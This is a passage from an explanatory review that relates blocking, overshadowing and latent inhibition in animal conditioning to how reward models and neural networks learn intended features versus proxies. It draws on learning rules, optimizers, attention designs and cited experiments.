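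Real preference data are probably closer to this than to the perfectly correlated example. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won only slightly more than half of the comparisons in WebGPT. Training a reward model on such data for long enough should remove any head start that length had, at least to the extent that the model behaves like a linear one, but one epoch may be too short.

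Even when the loss has a single minimum, that minimum may not give the intended feature more weight. Suppose the trials from both phases of the squared-error example are shuffled together, so that A sometimes appears alone and sometimes with B, always followed by an outcome of 1. Only a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B fits all the trials, so B ends up with no weight regardless of their order. Training on the joint trials alone would have given B half the weight. Shuffling helps only if the mixture contains examples whose outcomes A alone cannot predict.

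### Deep and shared representations

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyzed the size of a deep reward model's gradient for a single comparison. For the scoring head, the size equals the prediction error times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. For the rest of the network, the size is at most a similar product, provided that the network responds smoothly.

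Two solutions that differ by one wrong step can have almost identical representations, so even a badly misranked pair of this kind produces a weak update. If length has already made the error small, the pair contributes almost nothing.

On RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of the four categories. They then divided each pair's weight in the loss by its distance relative to a running average. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of base model and dataset, for example from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This shows that pairs with small distances receive too little training signal. The result is evidence about salience rather than blocking, because no cue was trained before the others.

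Depth also changes how fast a feature can recover. In a two-layer linear network, let a feature's strength s be the product of two weights, one in each layer, that start out equal. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so s grows at a rate of 2s times the error. While two features share the same error, the stronger one therefore changes faster, and the ratio of their strengths stays fixed.

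If A enters joint training at 0.972 and B at 0.01 in the two-layer model, B ends at about 0.010, compared with 0.5 in a control where both start at 0.01. The blocking index is 0.98, much as in the one-layer model, but the two models differ greatly in unblocking. If the outcome doubles to 2 when B is added, B reaches 0.51 in the one-layer model and only 0.02 in the two-layer model. These numbers are again calculations and assume that each feature has its own pair of weights. They suggest a deep network could stay blocked after a surprise that restores learning in rats.

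Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, simulated a similar competition in a network with two parallel pathways from the same input to the same output, each four layers deep. When they froze one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature, and the frozen pathway did not catch up after they released it. Freezing it between epochs 750 and 900 had a negligible effect. Competition was stronger in deeper networks, according to their equations, and networks with nonlinear units behaved similarly.

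In another run, Kleinman and colleagues also permanently removed one feature from the pathway that stayed active. The frozen pathway later learned that feature and no others. It could therefore still learn, but it had lacked unexplained error to learn from. Since both pathways received the same features, the experiment shows which pathway learns a feature, but not whether a proxy displaces an intended feature.

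Their work on matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a table, more closely resembles blocking. Pretraining on one task harmed performance on a second when brittle features learned from the first could already explain enough of the second task's data. The harm was again greater in deeper networks.

A network that learns the intended feature late may still keep the proxy. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer nonlinear networks that learn an easy misleading feature and a harder useful one from the same data. In the paper's simulations, the network kept the misleading feature after learning the useful one, and in one setting separate groups of units represented the two features.

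### Blocking within a model's context

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration of blocking in a trained network, but it studies how language models form associations while reading a text. During this process, the trained weights stay fixed and only a temporary memory changes, so the results do not show that blocking occurs when gradient descent trains the weights of a reward model.

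Attention is the mechanism by which a language model retrieves information from earlier tokens. In linear attention, the model keeps a memory matrix S of fixed size. Each token supplies a key k, which works as an address, and a value v, the content to store. Plain linear attention adds the product kᵀv to the memory every time. DeltaNet, a later design, first checks what the memory already returns for that key and writes only the difference:

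S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

Qiao shows that this matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term. The key corresponds to the cue, the value to the outcome, and the matrix to the associative strengths. If the cues are unrelated and the key for a pair of cues is the sum of their separate keys, the formula derived above gives a blocking index of 1 − (1 − β)ᵖ for DeltaNet's memory. With a rate of 0.3 and eight first-phase trials, the index is 0.942. For plain linear attention it is zero, because the memory stores each new value in full regardless of what it already predicts.

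To find out whether this survives training, Qiao trained small networks with one or two layers to recall which outcome was paired with each cue in lists of 4 to 16 pairs. The training data included no conditioning experiments. The test sequence paired A with an outcome four times, then A and B together with the same outcome four times. It also paired another cue, G, with a different outcome. Qiao then presented B and G together. A network that has learned about B should produce a mixture of the two outcomes, while a network in which A has blocked B should lean towards G's outcome.

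On this summation test, the blocking score was 0.259 for one-layer DeltaNet models, 0.020 for plain linear attention and 0.006 for softmax attention. Softmax attention is the standard kind, which keeps every earlier token and averages over them by similarity. Two-layer models scored 0.253 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for plain linear attention, but the estimate of that difference was imprecise because there were only three models of each type. Raising the number of first-phase trials from one to four increased the one-layer DeltaNet score by 0.087, in the direction the formula predicts.

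Trained DeltaNet showed much weaker blocking than the formula implies. The summation score is on a different scale from the formula, but Qiao also calculated the blocking index at successive points inside the one-layer models. The formula gave an index of about 0.96 at the learning rates the models had acquired. The actual index was 0.47 where the memory is read and 0.14 in the size of the final output.

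Most of the first drop came from how the models represented A and B together. DeltaNet rescales every key to length 1, so when the two cues are unrelated, adding B reduces A's contribution to about 71% of its usual prediction. The memory can then learn about B from the remaining error. This resembles Soto's explanation for the missing blocking effect in rodents. Ordinary networks also rescale their internal representations, so blocking in a reward model could be weaker than the linear calculation suggests.

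Forgetting weakens blocking too. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole memory at every step, much as weight decay shrinks a network's weights. Qiao calculated that if the memory loses 10% per step, the blocking index is 0.71 after one joint trial and 0.16 after 16. Without forgetting, it stays at 0.94.

Qiao's last comparison on blocking reverses the order of the two phases. In backward blocking, A and B first appear together with the outcome, then A appears alone with it, and the response to B falls although B was absent. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this drop. In Qiao's calculation for DeltaNet with unrelated cues, B's strength was 0.5 both before and after the trials with A alone. When the keys for A and B overlapped, B's strength rose.

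Unlike DeltaNet, MesaNet shows backward blocking. It recomputes the least-squares fit to everything in the context at each step, and its value for B fell from 0.5 to 0.0001 because the best joint fit gives B no value once A alone accounts for the outcome. Both designs reduce the same kind of squared error, so backward blocking distinguishes a learner that takes one corrective step per example, like DeltaNet, from one that refits all the examples, like MesaNet.

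*Learning to predict*, a chapter of *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains backward blocking in animals using a learner that tracks its uncertainty about each weight. After the joint trials, the learner has little uncertainty about the sum of the two weights but more about how that sum is divided between them. Evidence that A's weight is high then lowers the estimate for B, even when B is absent.

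Gradient descent on a reward model keeps no such record of uncertainty, but repeated passes over the same data can have a similar effect. In the shuffled squared-error example, B's weight first rises on the joint trials, then falls as the trials with A alone push A's weight towards 1. Each update makes only one correction, but together the updates bring the weights to the least-squares fit.

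## Overshadowing: features learned at the same time

In overshadowing, two new cues appear together from the first trial, and the system learns mostly about the more salient one. The effect requires a difference in salience but, unlike blocking, no earlier training phase.

### Pavlov's compound cues

*Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) described overshadowing in dogs. Pavlov's colleagues presented two cues together, followed by food or by acid in the mouth, and later counted the drops of saliva that each cue produced alone. When the cues belonged to different senses, one usually overshadowed the other almost completely, however often the dog had received the pair. For example, a touch on the skin overshadowed a cold stimulus, and a sound overshadowed a light.

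The more intense cue seemed to overshadow the weaker one. When the whistle and tone used in training sounded equally loud to a human listener, each later produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute. When the same whistle was paired with a fainter tone, the whistle later produced seven drops in half a minute and the tone only one.

A difference of seven drops to one does not establish overshadowing, because a faint tone may be a poor cue under any training. Establishing it requires a comparison with the same cue trained alone. Pavlov made that comparison only in passing, when he remarked that the ineffective cues could easily become powerful signals through separate training.

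The weak cue still contributed to the pair's effect. In one of Palladin's experiments, the outcome followed the pair but not the strong cue alone. The strong cue alone stopped producing saliva, but the pair kept its full effect. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain this. Each time the strong cue appears alone, it loses strength. The prediction for the pair is then too low, and the positive error strengthens both cues. Over many trials, the strength moves to the weak cue.

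Pavlov also found that training a dog with two cues together did not produce overshadowing if the dog had already learned about each cue separately. This result fits the rule less well, because the rule predicts that both cues lose strength during the joint training, as they did in Rescorla's later work, and that the more salient cue loses more. But Pavlov had only one experiment of this kind.

### How learning rules divide the outcome

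Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, all the cues present share the same error on every trial, so each cue's total gain is proportional to its salience. If they start at zero and training continues until the error vanishes, their strengths add up to λ, and

Vᵢ = λ αᵢ / Σαⱼ

A tone with salience 0.6 and a light with salience 0.2 therefore end at 0.75 and 0.25 when trained together, although each would have reached 1 alone. Salience always affects how fast the animal learns about a cue, and when cues compete it also sets their final strengths. The rule can produce overshadowing as complete as Pavlov's only if the difference in salience is much larger, or if dogs do not salivate at all to a weakly trained cue.

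Gradient descent on scaled inputs favours the larger feature more heavily. Let feature i take the value sᵢ when present, so that it contributes cᵢ = sᵢwᵢ to the prediction. Each step changes that contribution by ηsᵢ² times the error, so for an outcome r, the contributions end at

cᵢ = r sᵢ² / Σsⱼ²

A proxy feature three times as large as the intended feature supplies 9/10 of the prediction when the two are trained together. The intended feature supplies the other 1/10, although it would have supplied the whole prediction if trained alone.

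The table gives the intended feature's final share for several scales of the proxy. Adam rescales gradients, which cancels the effect of a feature's scale on its weight's growth, so both weights grow equally and each feature's contribution is proportional to its scale instead of the square of its scale. In the two-layer linear network, the product of each feature's two weights starts at 0.01. All these figures are calculations for features that always appear together.

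| Proxy's scale, relative to the intended feature | One layer, gradient descent | One layer, Adam | Two layers, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Qiao simulated the update rules behind several kinds of attention with a salience ratio of 3. Under DeltaNet's error-correcting rule, the weaker cue reached 0.135 of the strength it had when trained alone, close to the 0.1 in the table. Under rules with no shared error, it lost almost no strength. A recurrent network in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) also showed overshadowing. Neither cue predicted the outcome as strongly as it did when trained alone, but together they predicted it fully.

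A feature's scale also matters in nonlinear networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how strongly two features appeared in the input. When both predicted the label equally well, networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, as one would expect from the two-layer column.

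Most features of real data, such as correctness, have no obvious scale. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a substitute for scale based on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. A feature is highly available if its labels align with the directions in which the network learns fastest.

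Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the two contributions grow indefinitely while their ratio stays the same. Suppose the chosen answer in every pair exceeds the rejected one by three units of the proxy and one unit of the intended feature. After 10 units of training, the intended feature has 21% of the strength it would have gained alone. This share falls to 15% after 100 units and 12.5% after 10,000, and approaches 10% as training continues. Longer training therefore makes overshadowing slightly worse in such a model, although it slowly weakens blocking.

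### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect in classification networks. In their analysis, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction λ of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class.

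Every example of the class strengthens the common feature, but only a fraction strengthen the rare one. As the common feature grows, the network becomes confident about all the examples, including those that contain both features. The error on those examples shrinks, and the updates to the rare feature shrink with it. If training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an example with only the rare feature is at most

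σ(λ log((1 − δ)/δ))

With a rare feature in 10% of examples and a target of 99.99%, that limit is 72%.

Part of this weakness comes from having fewer examples, but most of it comes from competition with the common feature. In a linear version of the problem, the same amount of training without the common feature would bring confidence in the rare feature to about 99.9%, even though the rare feature appeared in only a tenth of the examples.

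The arrangement differs from Pavlov's because the common feature often appears without the rare one. It is closer to the shuffled squared-error trials, in which A sometimes appeared without B, and B ended with no strength regardless of its salience.

Frequency also matters in "knowledge overshadowing", a different effect in language models in which frequent facts displace rare ones. For example, a model asked about an obscure person may describe a famous namesake. The two facts usually come from different training texts, whereas in overshadowing as defined here, the cues appear in the same example and compete to predict the same outcome.

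Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. By comparison, a network in later work on gradient starvation reached 95.2% on small pictures of cats and dogs without an added brightness cue. The classifier clearly relied on brightness, but it may still have learned something about the animals' shapes.

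### A general theorem and a remedy

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) begins with points on a plane that belong to two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly leaves a narrow gap that a vertical line can pass through. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, although the vertical one is still informative. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding standard regularisers such as weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

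Pezeshki and colleagues analyzed a network that behaves almost linearly during training. They split the training data into independent directions, each with a strength, and treated these directions as features. One feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that when two features overlap slightly in the examples, the stronger starves the weaker if training uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, with weight decay.

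This matches overshadowing in the Rescorla-Wagner formula, where raising the tone's salience also lowers the light's final strength. It does not match blocking, because weight decay in a linear model removes any lasting effect of learning order.

The usual explanation of starvation, that the network learns one feature first and so removes the error needed to learn the other, sounds more like blocking within a single run. Whether this happens depends on the model. In the one-layer linear model, the two features' contributions keep a fixed ratio from the first step, so neither is learned first. In the two-layer model with a proxy three times as large, the intended feature has grown only from 0.010 to 0.026 by the time the proxy supplies half the prediction, and it ends at 0.032.

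The networks in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* go through both stages. The correct rule combines two inputs, neither of which predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. At first both features grow at similar proportional rates, but the shortcut receives a larger initial push. The network soon relies entirely on the shortcut, and the lack of error then suppresses learning of the rule for most of the run. When examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches zero, even if there is enough data to learn the rule without the shortcut present.

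Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty discourages extreme confidence. In their linearised analysis, each example's error settles at a nonzero level that does not depend on the other examples, so learning a strong feature can no longer eliminate the error on examples that need a weak one.

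The penalty cannot help when two features vary together in every example. It depends on the weights only through the output, so each weight's gradient is still proportional to its feature's scale, and the two features still contribute 0.9 and 0.1 of a linear model's prediction.

In the main experiment, networks classified handwritten digits as low or high. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test data, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%, so shape could be learned without colour.

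Starvation may not explain the whole failure. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, whereas colour predicted about 85% in training. Even a classifier that made the best possible use of both cues would follow colour whenever they disagreed, and would score 10% on the test. The network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned colour. On coloured images with no digit, it was as inaccurate as the ordinary network but less confident, so shape determined its predictions when both cues were present.

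The researchers also trained classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. In both tests, the improvement depended on tuning. In the digit experiment, every method could use the test environment for tuning, and the hair experiment required four separately tuned settings.

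### Which cues networks prefer

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made all cues equally predictive by having each one match the label perfectly in training. Their method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out which property of a card determines its category. In a simple version, the training pictures in one class might all be small red squares, and those in the other large blue circles. The researchers then tested new combinations, such as a small blue square, to see which cue determined the network's answer.

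They trained three kinds of network, with ten random starting points for each. On drawings of simple objects, the networks relied far more on colour than on any other cue. Two kinds classified new combinations almost perfectly by colour and were at chance on every other cue. The third, a 20-layer ResNet (a common image network), also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and age, but none of these cues fully explained their choices.

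The networks used scale when the researchers removed colour from the competing cues, and gender when the researchers removed ethnicity. The networks could therefore learn scale and gender, but learned less about them when a stronger cue was present, as in overshadowing.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to the cues' complexity. They measured the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation needed more than 273,000. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complex ones, so training should be more likely to end at a simple solution.

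The loss surface supported this account. The researchers first trained separate networks to rely on each cue, using data in which only that cue predicted the label. The loss was flatter around the colour networks than around the orientation networks. They then randomly changed each network's weights and retrained it on the data in which all cues agreed. The colour networks still used colour after large changes to their weights. The shape networks kept using shape after small changes but shifted towards colour after larger ones.

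This last result suggests that a network can keep using a less preferred cue if it learns that cue first. However, four cues are too few to separate complexity from learning speed, and counting solutions does not describe how gradient descent moves between them. The ranking is also not universal, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites image networks that prefer shape to colour.

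### Rules, shortcuts and optimizers

The optimizer could change which cue overshadows the other, because it determines how gradients of different sizes become updates. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial tasks with known rules. They compared Adam, gradient descent with momentum, and Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix more even across directions.

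In one task, the correct label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals. A strong cue matched the label in about 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Optimizer | Trained with the cue | Trained without it | With the cue, when it is right | With the cue, when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 67.2% | 80.4% | 98.2% | 35.7% |
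| Adam | 67.5% | 79.8% | 96.2% | 38.3% |
| Muon | 62.2% | 79.9% | 99.0% | 24.7% |

All three optimizers could learn the votes, but they did worse when the cue was available. Adam had almost no advantage over momentum, though the linear calculation predicts a difference. Muon relied on the cue most, although its updates are meant to be more even.

The comparison includes the control needed to test for overshadowing, but the cue was also a better predictor in training than the votes alone, so the training data justified some reliance on it. The lower test accuracy therefore reflects both weaker learning about the votes and a preference for the cue that would remain even if the network had fully learned the votes.

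In a second task, Muon's position reversed, and it was the least sensitive of the three optimizers to the misleading cue. The rule in this task depended on pairs of signals, and the cue matched about 65% of training labels. Reversing the cue changed 7% of Muon's predictions, compared with 74% in the voting task. Zhang and Liu point out that the tasks differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but neither result supports a fixed ranking of optimizers.

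Irrelevant inputs can cause similar failures. Another task had no misleading cue but added 3,044 inputs unrelated to the label. On the hardest half of the examples, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) under all 20 optimizer settings that Zhang and Liu tried. When they froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs but left the inputs in place, accuracy on those examples rose to 68–71% for the three main optimizers. Hiding the inputs only after ordinary training did not help.

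A possible explanation is that the network fitted accidental patterns in the irrelevant inputs, which left less error for learning the rule. Zhang and Liu did not establish that this was the cause. Freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, which may have helped for other reasons.

Competition does not explain every failure to learn a rule. In a fourth task, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed between 50% and 53% even when the researchers removed every misleading and irrelevant input from both training and testing. Without this control, they could have mistaken the failure for overshadowing.

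### Unused features and longer training

A network may represent the intended feature without using it in its answer. Zhang and Liu note that earlier researchers improved accuracy on neglected groups by retraining only a network's last layer, which implies that the earlier layers already contained useful information. They caution that their own test, which hid irrelevant inputs after training, cannot rule out this possibility, because a different final layer might still have recovered the rule.

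*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes a case in which the network would have learned little that this repair could use. When the shortcut is almost perfectly reliable, the first-layer weights for the rule barely grow. Poor accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a network from one that has learned the rule but doesn't use it. Training a new final layer on data without the shortcut can help distinguish them, provided the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

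Longer training may also recover a suppressed feature, but this depends on examples that contradict the shortcut. In simulations with enough of these examples, the network first relied too heavily on the shortcut. The contradictory examples then reduced the shortcut's weight, and several hidden units began to learn the rule after about 500 steps.

The same work gives a formula for how long the rule takes to overtake the shortcut in a simplified model with one hidden unit. If the rule starts with a strength of 0.01, this takes about 13 units of training time when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut, 59 when 1% do, and 404 when 0.1% do. If no examples contradict the shortcut, the rule never overtakes it.

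## Latent inhibition: features first met without reward

Latent inhibition is slow learning about a cue that was first presented repeatedly with no outcome. It requires only one cue, unlike blocking and overshadowing, which require two cues that appear together. If reward models behaved this way, a feature that varied in early training data without affecting the reward would be harder to learn later, even with no competing proxy.

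### The effect in animals

Lubow and Moore reported latent inhibition in 1959. According to *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018), animals that had met a cue ten times with no outcome needed 26 pairings with an outcome to reach a set level of responding, compared with 19 for a new cue. Rescorla later followed the learning trial by trial in rats pressing a lever for food. The rats gradually learned to stop pressing when a cue signalled a shock, and they took longer to learn this if they had already met the cue without a shock.

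The effect weakens if the surroundings change or a long time passes between the two phases. Theorists disagree about the cause. Some think the animal pays less attention to a cue that has signalled nothing, so the cue loses associability. Others think the animal learns the pairing at the normal speed, but its memory of the cue followed by nothing competes with the new memory at the test. A third possibility is that the animal pools its experience from both phases. After 80 exposures without the outcome and 20 pairings with it, the outcome has followed the cue only a fifth of the time, so a weak response is reasonable. Only the first explanation requires a lower learning rate.

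Conditioned inhibition also makes a cue slow to train. The animal learns that the cue signals the absence of an expected outcome, and the cue's associative strength falls below zero. In a summation test, a conditioned inhibitor reduces the response to another, already trained cue when the two appear together. Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) report in *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* that a cue the animal has only met alone does not pass this test. But a cue met in mixtures can. In *Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning*, Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall (2021) gave rats a flavour 16 times, mixing it with a different new flavour on each of the eight trials in a day. The rats were then slow to learn an aversion to it, as they were after 16 exposures to the flavour alone, but the flavour also reduced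 their response to another trained flavour.

In learned irrelevance, the cue and the outcome both occur in the first phase but are unrelated. In animals, this usually slows later learning more than exposure to the cue alone does.

### Doubts about human versions

Byrom and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of latent inhibition in adults. In 52 of them, people responded more slowly or less accurately to the familiar cue. The reviewers accept that result but argue that no study shows exposure alone caused it.

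In 39 studies, participants did another task during the first phase, such as counting repeated syllables while bursts of noise played. They then had to respond to the noise, and their slowness might reflect the difficulty of switching attention to something they had been ignoring. In other studies, participants knew in advance which outcome to predict. *Latent Inhibition in Schizophrenia and Schizotypy* gives the example of a task in which people pressed a button when they thought a letter predicted an X. Seeing a letter repeatedly without an X could teach them that the letter signals no X, which is conditioned inhibition.

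Another problem is that in most studies the comparison cue is the only new item in an otherwise familiar second phase, so it stands out and may be unusually easy to learn. *Novelty mismatch as a determinant of latent inhibition* (Haselgrove, Lagator and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing cues within a stream of other letters. When the other letters kept changing during training, people learned about the familiar cue better than the new one. When the other letters were familiar, the usual latent inhibition returned.

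*Latent inhibition in humans from simple stimulus exposure* (Aranzubia-Olasolo, Nelson and Sanjuán Artegain, 2024) has since reported two experiments in which the effect did not depend on a distracting task. This answers one of the objections, though the reversal that Haselgrove and colleagues found suggests that exposure does not always slow learning in people.

### Why prediction error is not enough

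Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a new cue with no outcome produces no prediction error, so its associative strength stays at zero. After a thousand such trials, the learner will therefore learn to associate the cue with an outcome at the same speed as a learner that never met the cue.

The same holds for a linear reward model under plain gradient descent. If the model learns from numerical scores, an example with a new feature and a score of zero produces no error. If it learns from comparisons, a feature that both answers have equally cancels out of the update. A comparison that people mark as a tie also has no effect when the model already scores the two answers equally.

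Plain gradient descent can still produce slow learning that resembles latent inhibition. Suppose one feature already predicts a reward, and a new feature appears with it on trials without reward. The error is negative, so the new feature's weight falls below zero, which is called conditioned inhibition. Learning that the new feature predicts reward then takes longer, because its weight must first return to zero.

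Depth also produces a small latent inhibition effect. In the two-layer linear network, a feature's strength changes faster the larger it is. The strength must start above zero, or the network could never learn. The network therefore predicts a small outcome when the feature first appears, and if no outcome follows, the negative error reduces the feature's strength. With a starting strength of 0.01, 50 units of training without an outcome reduce it to 0.005. The feature then takes 2.65 units of training with the outcome to reach half the outcome's value, compared with 2.30 without prior exposure. After 500 units without an outcome, it takes 3.50. By this calculation, even very long exposure slows learning only modestly. A larger effect requires each feature to have its own learning rate, which falls with exposure to that feature.

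### Associability rules

Mackintosh's rule and Pearce and Hall's both give each cue its own learning rate, but good prediction raises a cue's associability under Mackintosh's rule and lowers it under Pearce and Hall's. In a later version by Pearce, Kaye and Hall, the associability α of each cue present changes after every trial:

α ← γ |λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ) α

The bars mean that only the size of the error counts, and γ sets the weight of the latest trial. During exposure without an outcome the error is zero, so α shrinks by a fraction γ on each trial. With γ at 0.1, ten exposures reduce α to 35% of its starting value.

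Fixman and colleagues simulated the Pearce-Kaye-Hall rule and an extended version of Mackintosh's rule on three groups. One group had already seen a cue with no outcome, one had seen it with unrelated outcomes, and one had never seen it. The Pearce-Kaye-Hall rule produced latent inhibition, but it lowered associability less after unrelated outcomes than after no outcome, contrary to the animal data. The extended Mackintosh rule slowed learning after unrelated outcomes but showed no latent inhibition. A hybrid by Le Pelley, which multiplies the two kinds of associability, matched the order seen in animals, with the slowest learning after unrelated outcomes and the fastest for a new cue.

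Another experiment, which Pearce and Hall ran in 1979, favours their theory. They paired a tone with a weak shock 66 times, then with a strong one. These rats learned about the strong shock more slowly than rats whose earlier training had used a light, even though the tone had perfectly predicted the weak shock. Fixman and colleagues found that Mackintosh's extended rule wrongly predicts faster learning in this case. But neither the Pearce-Kaye-Hall rule nor Le Pelley's hybrid reproduced the human results of Haselgrove and colleagues, in which the direction of the effect depended on the surrounding letters.

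### Exposure as a reduction in uncertainty

Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, derives a falling learning rate from statistics. The learner uses a Kalman filter, a method for estimating quantities that drift over time from noisy observations. It stores an estimate w of each cue's strength and a variance Σ that measures its uncertainty about that estimate. For a single cue, a trial with outcome r changes both:

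k = (Σ + τ²) / (Σ + τ² + σ²)

w ← w + k (r − w)

Σ ← (1 − k)(Σ + τ²)

Here τ² is how much the true strength may drift between trials, and σ² is the noise in the outcome. The gain k acts as the learning rate. A learner that is very uncertain about a cue changes its estimate a lot after each observation.

Gershman's simulations start with w at 0 and Σ at 1, and set σ² to 1 and τ² to 0.01. On the first exposure, the gain is 1.01/2.01, or 0.502. The outcome is 0, as predicted, so w stays at 0. But the variance Σ falls to 0.498 × 1.01, or about 0.50, because the learner now has evidence that the cue's strength is near zero. After ten exposures the variance is 0.120, and the gain on the next trial is 0.130/1.130, or 0.115. The table continues the calculation with an outcome of 1.

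| Trial with the outcome | Gain, new cue | Strength, new cue | Gain, familiar cue | Strength, familiar cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

This account also explains why a delay after pre-exposure weakens latent inhibition. Uncertainty grows while the cue is absent, so after a gap of 50 trials the familiar cue's gain recovers from 0.115 to 0.39. A new cue's gain would rise only from 0.50 to 0.60 over the same gap.

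The same method works for value functions. Gershman describes Kalman temporal-difference learning, which tracks uncertainty about the weights of a value function. In one experiment, animals first met cue X without reward, then learned a sequence in which cue Z was followed by X and then by reward. They responded less to Z than animals that had not met X beforehand. Kalman temporal-difference learning reproduces this result, but ordinary temporal-difference learning does not.

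The filter's gain depends on which cues appear, not on the outcomes that follow them. Gershman acknowledges that the filter therefore cannot explain why inconsistent outcomes sometimes speed up later learning. A full filter also needs a lot of memory, because it stores a variance or covariance for every pair of weights. For a reward model with a billion weights, that would be about 10¹⁸ entries.

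A learner that refits all its data can show a similar effect without any explicit learning rate. After ten trials with no outcome and one with an outcome of 1, the least-squares estimate of the cue's strength is 1/11. MesaNet, the attention design that solves a least-squares problem over its whole context, should respond weakly to a cue with this history, and so should a linear reward model that makes many passes over a dataset containing both kinds of example. Both would respond weakly because they pool all the evidence, as in the third explanation of the animal results.

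### Step sizes that depend on the error

Richard Sutton's Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta method (IDBD), from 1992, gives every feature its own step size and adjusts it during training. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) sets out the rule:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ, with step size αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

δ is the prediction error, θ controls how fast the step sizes change, and hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the feature's weight. If the present error pushes the weight in the same direction as recent ones did, the step size grows, since a larger step would have arrived sooner. If the pushes keep reversing, it shrinks. *TIDBD* (2018) extended the method to temporal-difference learning and found that it could separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

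IDBD does not produce latent inhibition, because exposure to a feature alone does not change its step size. IDBD multiplies the step-size adjustment by the error, which is zero when a new feature appears with no outcome. Unrelated outcomes do produce errors, which push the feature's weight back and forth and shrink its step size, so IDBD does produce learned irrelevance.

The same is true of Adam, which sets the size of each weight's step from running averages of its gradient and its squared gradient. Zero gradients leave both averages at zero, just as if the feature had never appeared. Suppose instead that a feature's gradients are always the same size, but the early ones are random in sign and the later ones all point one way. At Adam's usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the feature's steps are on average ten times smaller than those of a feature with no history at the tenth later step, 3.2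 times smaller at the hundredth and 1.3 times smaller at the thousandth. The difference disappears if the second stage of training starts with fresh averages.

These figures follow from Adam's update rule for a single weight. The effect could be much weaker in a large network, which spreads a feature such as correctness over many weights that also serve other features.

### PH-attention

Qiao built a version of Pearce and Hall's associability into DeltaNet, the attention design whose memory follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The resulting PH-attention keeps a running record of the size of past errors for each feature of the key. A learned slope sets how strongly that record changes the rate of writing to memory. As before, the associations form while the model processes a text.

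In a controlled test with a fixed positive slope, PH-attention updated its memory 1.75 times as fast for a cue whose outcome had kept changing as for one whose outcome had stayed the same. DeltaNet updated at the same rate for both.

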